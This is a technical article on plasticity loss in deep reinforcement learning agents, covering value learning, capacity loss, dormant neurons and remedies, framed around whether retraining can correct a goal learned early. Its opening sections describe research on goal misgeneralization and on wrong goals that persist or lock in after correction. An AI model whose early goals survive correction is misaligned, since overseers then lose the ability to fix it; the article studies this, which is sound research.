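# Plasticity Loss in Reinforcement Learning Agents and the Lock-In of Early Behavior

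## What plasticity, goals and lock-in mean for a learning agent

Plasticity loss is a decline in a neural network's ability to learn from new data, caused by its earlier training. It occurs in several branches of machine learning. It is a particular problem in deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns to act by trial and error, because the data keep shifting as the agent's behavior changes. Typically, an affected agent improves for a while, stalls, and then learns little from experience that would help a new agent improve.

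Most research treats plasticity loss as a performance problem, but it also matters for safety. When developers find that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, the obvious remedy is to correct the reward and train the agent further. This assumes the agent can still learn. If it can't, behavior from early in training might be permanent. Whether this worry is justified depends on exactly what the agent can no longer do.

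### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward in the long run.

An example maze has two rooms joined by a doorway, with a red lamp in the west room and a green lamp in the east room. The agent starts in the doorway, steps into one of the rooms and touches the lamp there, which ends the episode. Touching the red lamp gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. The policy is little more than the probability that the agent steps west.

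Stepping west earns nothing in itself, since the reward comes one step later. To learn that the step was a good one, many agents estimate a value function. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the total future reward to expect from a state under a given policy, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor γ. Agents commonly learn these values by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects an estimate after every step:

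$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The agent has just moved from state s to state s′ and received reward r, and α is a step size. The value target is r + γV(s′). The TD error is the term in brackets, which is the difference between this target and the current estimate.

Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and the agent goes west on every trip. On the first trip, the step out of the doorway earns no reward and leads to a room whose estimated value is still zero, so the doorway's estimate stays at zero. The step to the lamp earns a reward of 1 and raises the west room's estimate to 0.5. On the second trip, the doorway's target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its estimate rises halfway there, to 0.225. On the third trip, the target is 0.675. The doorway's estimate keeps rising toward 0.9, the correct value for an agent that always goes west.

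The doorway's target includes the agent's own estimate for the next room. Using an estimate this way is called bootstrapping. In Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* contrasts it with Monte Carlo methods, which wait for the episode to end and use the actual reward. The chapter gives the example of a commuter who expected a 30-minute drive but is still stuck on the highway after 25 minutes. The commuter can raise the forecast to 50 minutes immediately instead of waiting to get home. Bootstrapping speeds up learning, but it also makes the targets change even when the environment doesn't. In the toy maze, the doorway's target went from 0 to 0.45 to 0.675 while the maze stayed the same. Change during training in the inputs a network sees or the targets it must fit is called nonstationarity.

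A table can hold every estimate for a maze this small. For a video game or a robot it can't, so deep reinforcement learning puts a neural network in the table's place. All states then share one set of weights, and an update meant for one state shifts the estimates for others. Three designs come up constantly:

- A deep Q-network, or DQN, is the classic value-based agent. As *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) describes it, a single network takes in the state and predicts one value for each possible action. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest prediction, and it trains on a replay buffer, a store of past experience.
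- An actor-critic agent learns a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic), and uses the critic's estimates to train the actor.
- Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a popular actor-critic method that learns from the current policy's own recent experience and restrains how far each update can move that policy. It favors actions that turned out better than the critic expected.

### Losing plasticity

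A high error on a new task does not by itself show that a network has lost anything, because the task may simply be hard. The usual yardstick is therefore a network with no past. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, say that a network has lost plasticity if it cannot optimize its objective as effectively as a randomly initialized one. In simplified form:

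$$\text{plasticity loss} = L_{\text{history}} - L_{\text{fresh}}$$

The first term is the final loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on the last task for a network trained on a series of tasks. The second is the final loss for a network of the same design that starts from fresh random weights and trains on that last task alone for the same number of steps. If the first network ends at 0.30 and the second at 0.10, the plasticity loss is 0.20. A negative number means that the earlier training helped, which is what people hope for when they fine-tune a pretrained model. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) examines the finding that a pretrained model may generalize less well than a fresh one, even when the pretraining data and the later training data come from the same distribution.

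Berariu and colleagues use "plasticity" to refer to performance on unseen data, while Lyle and colleagues use it to mean the ability to reduce the training objective. A network may fit its training data as well as ever and still do worse on new examples. Lyle and colleagues' sense is more basic for value learning, because a critic that cannot fit its next set of targets has little to generalize from. A network's target-fitting capacity is how well it can fit new targets from its current weights within a fixed amount of training.

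Researchers can measure plasticity before the real task changes. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) uses probe tasks, which are a range of new objectives, such as ones derived from the outputs of a randomly initialized network. It trains copies of the network saved at different points in training on these probes and compares how well they learn. Because every copy gets the same probes, differences between copies aren't due to probe difficulty. Copies that have lost plasticity often show internal damage, such as dormant neurons (units that hardly activate) or a low feature rank (few independent directions in the network's internal features).

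The definition does not require plasticity loss to be permanent. Lyle and colleagues point out that a network can enter a region of weight space where optimization is slow and later escape it. A bad score at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the network will never learn the task.

"Plasticity" also has a broader meaning. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines the plasticity of a whole agent as the influence its observations have on its actions, measured in units of information. By that measure, an agent with frozen weights can be quite plastic if it responds to what it observes, for example by turning left when it sees a wall on the right, even though it can't learn a new task through its weights. Research on agents that face one task after another uses the word in a sense closer to the network one. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement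 Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as the ability to learn new tasks after earlier ones, and stability as the ability to keep performing the earlier ones.

### What counts as a goal

The agent in the maze is rewarded for touching the red lamp, but it may have learned to go west rather than to seek red lamps. As long as the red lamp is in the west room, both behaviors earn the same reward. We can only distinguish them by swapping the lamps and seeing where the agent goes.

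Defined behaviorally, an agent's goal is what its choices consistently favor, including in situations it did not train on. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call behavior consistent with a goal when one can view it as performing some task well, without further tuning. Their definition does not require the agent to represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. A limitation is that several goals may be consistent with the same behavior, since every test covers a finite number of situations and the agent may favor something else in the next one.

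Still, the definition can be tested. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in small mazes. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, testing 276 pairs of objects for 100 episodes each. If an agent has something like a goal, a single score per object should summarize its choices, with the chance of choosing A over B depending only on the difference between their scores. Brown and Young fitted these scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the favorite in each remaining pair. They were right 89.73% of the time. Training had given the agents no reason to choose between unfamiliar pairs in any orderly way, so the result is some support for describing them as having goals, at least in toy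 mazes.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. An agent in the platform game CoinRun likewise ran past the coin. The reward had been correct throughout. By contrast, when Shah and colleagues flipped one agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Better skills might fix that failure of capability, but they would not make the maze agent seek the cheese. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a more accurate model of the world can make matters worse if an agent plans toward the wrong goal, because the agent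 then reaches that goal more reliably.

Suppose the developers now change the maze's reward, so that the green lamp gives a reward of 1 and the red lamp gives none, and train the agent further. Correction is further training of this kind, meant to replace an unwanted goal with the intended one. If the red lamp still guides the agent's choices in some situations afterwards, that is goal persistence. Lock-in is goal persistence that continued training on the corrected reward fails to remove. A preference for red that remains after a short retraining run is persistence, but it may not be lock-in, because longer training might remove it.

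### Why an agent may go on as before

Suppose the agent still heads for the red lamp after the switch, in the training maze or another one. This behavior has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The network may be unable to fit the new targets. The agent has made plenty of trips east and the rewards are in its replay buffer, yet its estimate for the east room hardly rises. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, devised a neat check for this kind of trouble. They trained an actor-critic agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run, with nine network updates for every step of experience, and it did poorly. They then started a new agent with fresh weights and handed it the failing agent's replay buffer. Its returns climbed quickly toward the best achievable. The old agent's data had been good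 enough, and its networks could not make use of them. (The new agent also went on to collect data of its own, so the check doesn't isolate the weights perfectly. Nor did the reward change at any point, so it says nothing about goals.)

An agent may also keep its early behavior because it never gathers the experience that would change it. Its network may still be able to learn, but the agent always steps west, so it has never seen the green lamp give a reward. Supervised learning avoids this problem because the learner is given the right answer whatever it does. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) works out the difference for a simple problem without bootstrapping. Let J be the probability that the policy takes the correct action. The expected update scales with J(1 − J) when the agent learns from its own choices, and with 1 − J under supervised learning. For an agent that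 correctly goes east once in a hundred episodes, those factors are 0.0099 and 0.99, so it learns a hundred times more slowly from its own choices. If it never goes east, the first factor is zero, and restoring the network's plasticity would not help. The agent needs exploration, which means trying actions other than the ones it currently estimates to be best.

The remaining explanation is that the agent has fully learned the new task, but the old goal survives in situations that training didn't cover. The agent walks to the green lamp every time in the training maze, but in a maze with a red lamp and an unfamiliar object, it goes to the red lamp. The formula for plasticity loss could give zero here, since the network fitted its new targets as well as a fresh one would have. The old goal shows only in the agent's choices outside training. Brown and Young found this kind of persistence in their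 agents, which kept values from a first stage of training after a second stage with a different goal.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. Nikishin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which an agent that learns badly behaves badly, collects poor data and so finds it harder to recover. The definitions of Shah and colleagues still help distinguish the faults. They count a model as having a capability if a little tuning, compared with learning from scratch, brings it out, and they define goal misgeneralization as requiring that the model be capable of the intended goal. A network that can neither perform the new task nor learn it in reasonable time doesn't meet that condition, however persistent its behavior looks.

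Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that an AI system can remain visibly competent while losing the conditions that future correction depends on, and they cite plasticity loss as an empirical analogue. Their main concern is agents that modify themselves, but it also applies to ordinary training, where it raises two questions. When a network loses plasticity, does the agent keep the goal it learned first, or does that goal decay along with everything else? And when a method restores the network's plasticity, does correction change the old goal, or does the agent just learn the new task while keeping that goal?

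## How moving value targets reduce a network's capacity to learn

The values that a value network has to predict change whenever the agent's behavior improves. By the time developers correct a faulty reward, the network may have gone through thousands of these changes, which can leave it less able to fit the next set of values.

### From a better policy to a new learning problem

Suppose the maze agent uses an actor-critic method and steps west on one trip in ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, the doorway is worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The critic learns that the west room is better, and the actor shifts until the agent steps west nine times in ten. The doorway is now worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the critic must replace the prediction of 0.09 it had only just learned. The data have also changed, since most recent experience comes from the west room.

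*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* points out that bootstrapping also moves the value targets, even if the policy and inputs stay fixed. Designers usually slow this movement with a target network, an older copy of the value network that supplies the estimates used in the targets. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes this copy as a slowly updated objective that reduces oscillations. In the common version, the copy stays frozen for a while and is then updated all at once to match the current network, so the targets move in jumps.

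Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, treat each round of this process as a new learning problem. A supervised network normally starts from random weights, chosen by methods that researchers have spent decades tuning for easy training, but a value network starts each round from the weights left by the previous one.

In 2024, Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorize random labels for images of handwritten digits, then reshuffled the labels and kept training. The network first went through an "erasing" phase, in which it lost confidence in its old answers. Only in a second phase, "disentanglement", did it learn to separate the images in the new way. The number of dead units, which output zero for every image, jumped during erasing. Early updates tended to push a unit's input up or down for all images at once, and the gradients were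 large, so many units got stuck at zero. Some recovered later. DQN agents go through a comparable cycle. Their TD loss rises as they take in new information and falls as they consolidate it, according to *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025).

### Capacity loss

An early account of how such changes add up came from Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*. They defined target-fitting capacity as

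$$C = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x))^2\big], \qquad \theta' = \mathcal{O}(\theta_0, P_X, f)$$

Here f is a randomly drawn target function, x is an input from the distribution P_X, and g is the network. The optimizer 𝒪 starts from the current weights θ₀, trains on f for a fixed budget, and ends at θ′. C is the average squared error that remains, so a higher C means less capacity. The definition allows any family of targets, but the experiments used ones unrelated to the agent's own predictions. In a game with almost no rewards, a network that could only output zero would fit its real value targets nearly perfectly, so testing on those targets would not reveal its limited capacity.

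Their first test, which involved no agent, trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, using the outputs of a random network as targets. Every few thousand training steps, they drew a new random network for the targets and kept training the same weights, for 30 rounds in total. In the smaller networks, the error at the end of each round grew from one round to the next. The largest networks, with around a million parameters, benefited from the earlier rounds. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* later widened networks until they filled a GPU's memory. On simple tasks built from image classification, however, this reduced plasticity loss but didn't eliminate it.

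Lyle, Rowland and Dabney then tested saved copies of DQN and two of its descendants, QR-DQN and Rainbow, on Atari games. They trained each copy to fit random targets on states from its own replay buffer. (The main text gives the training budget as 50,000 steps, but an appendix gives it as 10,000.) Copies saved later in training were on average "modestly worse" at this in most games. This is evidence that working agents lose capacity, but not that their networks stop learning.

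The severe cases came from games with sparse rewards, above all Montezuma's Revenge. There the feature rank of several agents fell, and QR-DQN's features collapsed: the network produced nearly the same internal features for every state. The likely reason is simple. If an agent has never found a reward, the correct value of everything it has seen is zero, and a network can fit that by shrinking its features toward zero. In an idealized model with infinitely many output heads, whose weights stay fixed, the features Φ follow

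$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I - \gamma P)}\,\Phi_0$$

where P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the current policy. As training time t grows, the features vanish. QR-DQN is close to this model because it has many outputs, all fitting zero. The damage in this case comes from targets that hardly move for a long time. It matters once a reward finally appears and the network has to tell states apart. On a version of Pong without penalties for lost points, one unlucky agent collapsed and made progress only after its features had recovered.

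The remedy they proposed, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), adds k extra linear outputs to the network's last hidden layer. It penalizes the network when these outputs drift from scaled-up versions of what they were at the start of training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InFeR}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(g_i(x;\theta) - \beta\, g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2\Big]$$

In this formula, θ₀ stands for the weights at initialization. The main experiments used ten extra outputs and a scale β of 100. Features that have shrunk to zero cannot reproduce these outputs, so the penalty discourages collapse.

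InFeR improved Rainbow on balance across 57 Atari games, with the largest gains where Rainbow played far below human level. In Montezuma's Revenge, a Double DQN agent, which explores only by taking occasional random actions, scored zero throughout training, but with InFeR it overtook ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million of 200 million frames. Part of the difficulty of this game, which researchers had treated as a test of exploration, turned out to be learning from rewards once the agent found them. InFeR also slowed learning in some games, such as Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this slowdown and sometimes reversed it, which suggests that InFeR's penalty had been using capacity the network needed to represent values.

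In 2024, Lyle and colleagues found that InFeR did not consistently beat a plain combination of layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer, and a penalty on large weights. In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey revised in 2026, Klein, Luther and colleagues still count InFeR as promising. But they leave open whether low feature rank causes plasticity loss or merely accompanies it, and they don't include feature rank in the measurements they recommend. They also conclude that general-purpose regularization tends to outperform methods designed to preserve plasticity.

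### One network, many policies

An Atari agent may perform poorly because of problems with exploration as well as learning. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, separated the two in an illustration using the game Up n Down. They trained an agent for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they sampled states that it visits and estimated their values from the rewards that followed. They then trained a single network on these sets of values in order, switching to a new set every 1,000 iterations.

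A network with fresh weights could fit every set of targets, but the network that carried its weights along took longer to reduce its error with each new set. One would expect learning to get faster, because the policies came from the same agent playing the same game, and practice on one should help with the next.

A sequence of improving policies was enough to cause the slowdown. Poor exploration can't explain it, since the researchers fixed the data in advance, and bootstrapping can't either, since the targets came from real returns and not from the network's own estimates. The illustration doesn't show whether the new states or the new values were responsible, as both changed from one set of data to the next.

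### Why growing targets are harmful

An agent that gets better at its task usually collects more reward, so its targets tend to grow. With a squared loss, the gradients can grow with them. For a prediction ŷ and a target y,

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{d\hat{y}} = \hat{y} - y$$

If the network predicts 1 and the target moves to 10, the error and the size of the gradient are both 9. If the network then learns to predict 10 and the target moves to 100, both are 90. The target grew tenfold each time, but the second change produced a gradient ten times as large. Klein and colleagues describe how such gradients can make a network's weights grow rapidly, which causes further problems.

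Large targets can reduce a network's capacity to learn even when they do not change. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on fixed random targets, all shifted upward by the same constant, and then gave them new random targets. The larger the constant had been, the worse the networks did on the new task. Because the first targets were fixed, nonstationarity could not have caused the damage. Their analysis suggests that the network stores the constant along a single direction in its features, and that this direction comes to dominate the others.

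Value learning can produce targets whose average grows during training. Suppose an agent sees an endless series of images and earns a reward of 1 for each one it labels correctly. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the agent will label all later images correctly, a correct label now is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth 99. Only the difference of 1 matters for choosing a label, but both values include a shared 99. Earlier work had found that DQN agents lose plasticity on this task, and Lyle and colleagues attribute the loss to the growing average of the targets rather than to the mere fact that the targets change.

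A growing average can't be the whole explanation, because networks also lose plasticity on reshuffled labels, whose average doesn't grow. In that case, how abruptly the labels change matters. The same researchers re-randomized between 1% and 100% of an image dataset's labels at a time, making small changes more often so that the total amount of change stayed equal. Changes of 1% did little harm, while changes of 10% made performance decline much faster. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that reports of plasticity loss in continual learning come from tasks that change rapidly. Experiments that replace every label at once may therefore overstate plasticity loss in an agent whose values drift slowly.

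### Why classification losses help

One way to avoid the large gradients is to turn value prediction into classification. The designer lays out a row of bins that covers the possible values, and the network predicts a probability for each bin. In the "two-hot" version, a target of 3.7 becomes a probability of 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4. The network trains with a cross-entropy loss, whose gradient for the raw score of bin i is

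$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - q_i$$

where p is the predicted probability and q the target probability. Both lie between 0 and 1, so no component can exceed 1 in size. A move from 10 to 100 shifts probability from one bin to another and pushes no harder than a move from 1 to 10. The bins do have to reach 100 from the start.

Lyle and colleagues reported in 2024 that the two-hot loss appeared to remove plasticity loss entirely on the image-labeling task with a discount factor of 0.99. It failed with a discount factor of zero because the network's predictions over the bins had become so confident that the loss spiked on a new task. Blending some uniform probability into the targets eased this problem. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* had already reported that the two-hot loss preserved plasticity but made the learned policy less stable in several cases.

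Klein and colleagues judge that classification losses usually preserve plasticity better than regression, but that nobody has a theory of when they will. Squared error does substantially better than classification losses in the Atari games Phoenix and Alien. The survey lists both among the games in which agents lose plasticity, so the bounded gradients of classification losses evidently don't solve the problem in every game.

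### Changing targets or changing inputs

Researchers disagree about which kind of nonstationarity causes plasticity loss. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that changing targets cause it. When they trained a network on images, the number of dormant neurons fell if the labels stayed fixed but rose if the labels were shuffled during training, with a sharp increase at every shuffle. They then trained agents on a fixed dataset of past play, so that the policy could not affect the inputs, and dormant neurons still accumulated. The number fell when they replaced the moving value targets with fixed random ones.

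These comparisons are well designed, but they measure dormant neurons, which are a symptom of plasticity loss. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024) take the opposite view in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*. According to Klein and colleagues, they argue that a network can in theory adjust to new labels by changing only its output layer, whereas new inputs may require it to relearn its internal features. Changing labels would then have more to do with forgetting old tasks than with losing the ability to learn new ones.

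The argument works if the existing features distinguish the inputs that the new targets distinguish. In the maze, a network that can tell the two rooms apart needs only a new output layer when the reward moves from the red lamp to the green one. But training tends to give similar features to inputs with similar targets, as Lyle, Rowland and Dabney note. If two rooms have both been worth zero for a long time, the network may represent them almost identically. No output layer can then give them different values, so the network must also learn new features when their targets change.

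Both kinds of change may matter, in different ways. In experiments on image data, *PLASTIC* (2023) found that adapting to new inputs and adapting to new labels benefit from different remedies. The 2026 theory by Wu and colleagues includes both as separate terms. Consider an agent that has just minimized its loss on all earlier episodes and now adds its k-th episode to the replay buffer. The old data, under the old targets, contribute no gradient, so what remains is

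$$\nabla L_k = \frac{1}{k}\,(\text{gradient from the newest episode}) + (\text{gradient from target drift})$$

After 1,000 episodes, the newest episode has a weight of only 0.001. Wu and colleagues argue that this fading signal can leave training stuck, and they improved several algorithms by sampling recent experience more often. The fading signal would also slow a correction if the maze's reward changed after 1,000 episodes, because the first trip under the new reward would make up only about a thousandth of the buffer.

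Gradients are large when targets jump, and small when targets have settled and new data are a tiny share of the buffer, so fading gradients are compatible with the account in which gradients grow from 9 to 90. The theory does not show which term matters more in practice. Its 1/k result leaves out the drift term, and doing so is exact only for the last step of an episode, where the target is just the reward.

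Klein and colleagues consider nonstationarity the most likely cause of plasticity loss, but they regard the link between moving targets and dormant neurons as a correlation, not an established cause. Researchers also lack a way to measure how nonstationary a learning problem is, so they cannot easily compare the amount of change in targets with the amount of change in inputs.

### Many updates per step

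The replay ratio is the number of network updates per step of experience. The original DQN used 0.25, or one update for every four steps. Agents often do worse at higher ratios, even though more updates should help them learn more from scarce data. Sokar and colleagues raised DQN's ratio from 0.25 to as much as 2 and found more dormant neurons and lower scores. One explanation is that the agent fits its first few experiences too closely. Klein and colleagues also cite a hypothesis that extra updates make the targets more unstable early in training, when the value estimates are least accurate.

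Neither explanation makes the replay ratio the root cause of plasticity loss. Klein and colleagues conclude that high ratios amplify the loss, because it also occurs without them. The Up n Down network lost plasticity on fixed datasets. In Phoenix, a standard Double DQN agent stopped improving. Nikishin and colleagues doubled its final score by adding new trainable weights that didn't change its predictions at first. Lowering the replay ratio may slow the damage, but it doesn't stop the targets from moving.

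Moving targets can also make an agent fail by destabilizing TD learning itself. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained actor-critic agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise. Plasticity loss was strongest early in training, but in the most difficult noisy settings, the main cause of failure was this instability rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

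## Dormant and saturated neurons

As a value network's targets keep changing, some of its neurons can stop responding to any input. A neuron, or unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the preactivation, and applies a fixed activation function to it. Most of the networks in this research use the ReLU, which outputs the preactivation if it is positive and zero otherwise.

### The dormancy score

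Sokar and colleagues score each neuron by comparing its average activation with the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here h_i(x) is the output of neuron i for input x, and H is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. Suppose a layer has four neurons with average activations of 2.0, 1.5, 0.49 and 0.01. The layer mean is 1.0, so the scores equal the activations, and with a threshold of 0.025 only the last neuron is dormant. (The paper describes the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but under its formula they average 1.)

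Because the score is relative, it cannot show whether a whole layer's activations are shrinking. If all four activations shrank a hundredfold, every score would stay the same. An agent whose features collapse toward zero in a game without rewards could therefore have few dormant neurons.

### Dormant neurons in Atari agents

Sokar and colleagues tracked DQN agents on Atari games, with five runs per experiment. For this analysis they set the threshold at zero, so a neuron counted as dormant only if it output exactly zero on every sampled state. The share of dormant neurons rose steadily throughout training. It also rose in a newer, more sample-efficient Atari agent and in actor-critic agents that controlled simulated robots. Doubling or quadrupling the width of DQN's layters left the percentage about the same. In the comparisons described earlier, the number of dormant neurons kept rising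 when the data were fixed, and fell when the targets were fixed as well.

To see whether dormant neurons wake up again, the researchers compared the set of neurons that were dormant at each point (X) with the set that had been dormant before (Y):

$$\text{overlap}(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|, |Y|)}$$

The overlap increased during training, which suggests that dormant neurons tend to stay dormant. But the measure can miss revivals. If ten neurons have been dormant and only five of them still are, the overlap is 5/5 = 1, even though the other five have revived.

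A stronger test was to delete every neuron found dormant during training, which did not hurt the agent's performance. Deleting a neuron cannot change what the agent does in states where that neuron outputs zero, so part of this result was guaranteed. But the agent also did just as well in later training, so the deleted neurons were not about to become useful. Actor-critic agents also performed as well as before when their dormant neurons were deleted every 200,000 steps.

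An agent can therefore keep its current behavior while losing the capacity to learn a new one. The maze agent could continue walking to the red lamp without a mistake. Its behavior would not reveal how much of its network had stopped responding, so developers might not notice the loss until they changed the reward.

To test how well an agent can learn something new, which the deletion test does not show, Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN agent on the game Demon Attack for 40 million frames at a replay ratio of 1, which produces many dormant neurons. They then trained its network to reproduce the outputs of a well-performing agent's network, and did the same with a freshly initialized network. The fresh network improved steadily. The old one got worse as training went on, and more of its neurons became dormant. This is clear plasticity loss, but the networks differed in more than their dormant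 neurons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dormancy.

### Dead, saturated and linearized units

A neuron can become less useful for learning without becoming dormant. Training changes a neuron's weights using a gradient that is multiplied by the slope of the activation function, so the weights do not change where the slope is zero.

A ReLU unit is dead if its preactivation is negative for every input. Its output and slope are then zero, and it stays dead unless the layers below it change its inputs. A unit is saturated if its preactivations all lie where the activation function is nearly flat. A tanh unit, for example, outputs values between −1 and 1. At a preactivation of 5, its output is 0.9999 and its slope is about 0.0002, so almost no gradient gets through. Klein and colleagues point out that such a unit is not dormant, because its output is high.

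A linearized unit has the opposite problem to a dead one. Its preactivation is positive for every input, so the ReLU outputs it unchanged. Gradients still pass through the unit, but it no longer adds the nonlinearity that lets a network represent complicated functions. Lyle and colleagues call these "zombie units".

| Unit | Output | Gradient passed back | Dormancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ReLU | Zero for every input | None | Zero |
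| Saturated tanh | Close to 1 or −1 for every input | Almost none | Usually high |
| Linearized ReLU | Equal to the preactivation | All of it | Usually high |
| Dormant but live ReLU | Small on average | Some, for inputs that activate it | Below the threshold |

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, propose scoring neurons by the size of their gradients instead of their outputs. They tested both scores on a modern network, with layer normalization and shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, that learned to make a simulated dog walk. The output-based dormancy score missed neurons with small gradients and flagged a significant number with large ones. They also followed 1,000 neurons with very small gradients, and none later rose above the threshold, which supports the finding that inactive neurons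 rarely recover. However, a small gradient may only mean that the network's error is already low, not that the neuron is damaged.

### Why a change of task silences neurons

In the "erasing" phase, updates shift a unit's preactivation the same way for every input. Depending on the direction, this can kill the unit or linearize it. Some units later recover, which Lyle and colleagues attribute to gradients becoming more varied once the network starts learning the new labels.

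The optimizer can make the damage worse. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides a running average of recent gradients by a running estimate of their typical size, which it updates more slowly. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* describes how this lag makes updates too large when gradients suddenly grow, as they can when labels are reshuffled or an agent updates its target network. With Adam's standard settings, if a weight's gradient has long been 0.01 and jumps to 1, the tenth update after the jump is more than six times its normal size. In a small network that was memorizing reshuffled labels, such updates killed most of the ReLU units.

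Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, offer an explanation for why units so often move down. As a network learns a task, its output weights come to match the task's labels, so an active unit supports the old answers. When new labels make those answers wrong, turning the unit down reduces the error. In a simplified model with random labels, the average downward push on unit i is proportional to

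$$\kappa \sum_n K_n\,\varphi(z_{in})\,\varphi'(z_{in})$$

Here κ measures how closely the output weights match the old labels, z_in is the unit's preactivation for image n, and φ and φ′ are the activation function and its slope. K_n depends on the layer's inputs and is at least 1 if none of them is negative. For a ReLU, the product φφ′ is never negative, so no image pushes the unit back up. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, 82% to 100% of live units moved down in the first 200 updates after a change of labels. The formula usually gave the right direction for the push but accounted for only 13% to 60% of its size.

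Units can also die for reasons unrelated to changing targets. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, trained Atari agents whose image-processing layers kept their random initial weights. Most of the screen in Pong is a bright background that hardly changes, so the inputs to the next layer form a tight cluster far from zero. Each ReLU unit is on for inputs on one side of a boundary and off for inputs on the other. A randomly placed boundary usually misses such a cluster, so the unit is on for every screen or off for every screen. Subtracting the average screen from every screen increased the number of units that stayed alive in that layer from between 3 and 6 to between 59 and 63, out of 64.

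### Where and when agents lose plasticity

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, investigated which part of an agent loses plasticity. Their agents learned to control simulated bodies from images, using an actor, a critic and an encoder that turns images into features. The researchers measured the fraction of active units, those with an output above zero. A linearized ReLU unit counts as fully active by this measure. They compared agents trained with and without data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Augmentation greatly improved learning and brought the critic's active fraction back almost to that of a fresh network. The active fractions of the encoder and actor followed similar trends with and without augmentation.

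Two further experiments suggest that the critic is the bottleneck. When the agents used a pretrained encoder with fixed weights, augmentation still made a large difference, so poor image features could not explain the slow learning. The researchers also tried plasticity injection, which adds new trainable weights and had doubled an agent's score in Phoenix. Applying it to the critic after a million steps without augmentation improved performance markedly. In a walking-robot task with augmentation, applying it to either the actor or the critic made no difference.

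The timing of the loss also mattered. Turning augmentation off after the critic had recovered did no harm, but turning it on late did not rescue an agent whose critic had already lost its plasticity. Ma and colleagues attribute this to early targets, which are far from the true values and change a great deal because they come from poor estimates and little experience. Bordne and Biedenkapp's finding that plasticity loss is strongest early in training fits this account.

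Ma and colleagues used the same idea to choose a replay ratio. They started at 0.5 and switched to 2 only when the critic's active fraction had leveled off. On a task where a four-legged robot learns to run, this schedule gave an average return of 784 after two million steps, compared with 579 for a constant ratio of 0.5 and 417 for a constant ratio of 2.

"Irrecoverable" is too strong a word for the early loss, because injecting fresh weights into the critic helped after a million steps. In another test, augmentation helped agents recover after 100,000 updates on only 2,000 steps of experience.

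They call the critic's later, slower decline "benign" because the critic is by then approaching the correct values for its task. They limit this judgment to agents that learn only one task. If developers later correct the reward, the agent may need the units it could spare on the original task.

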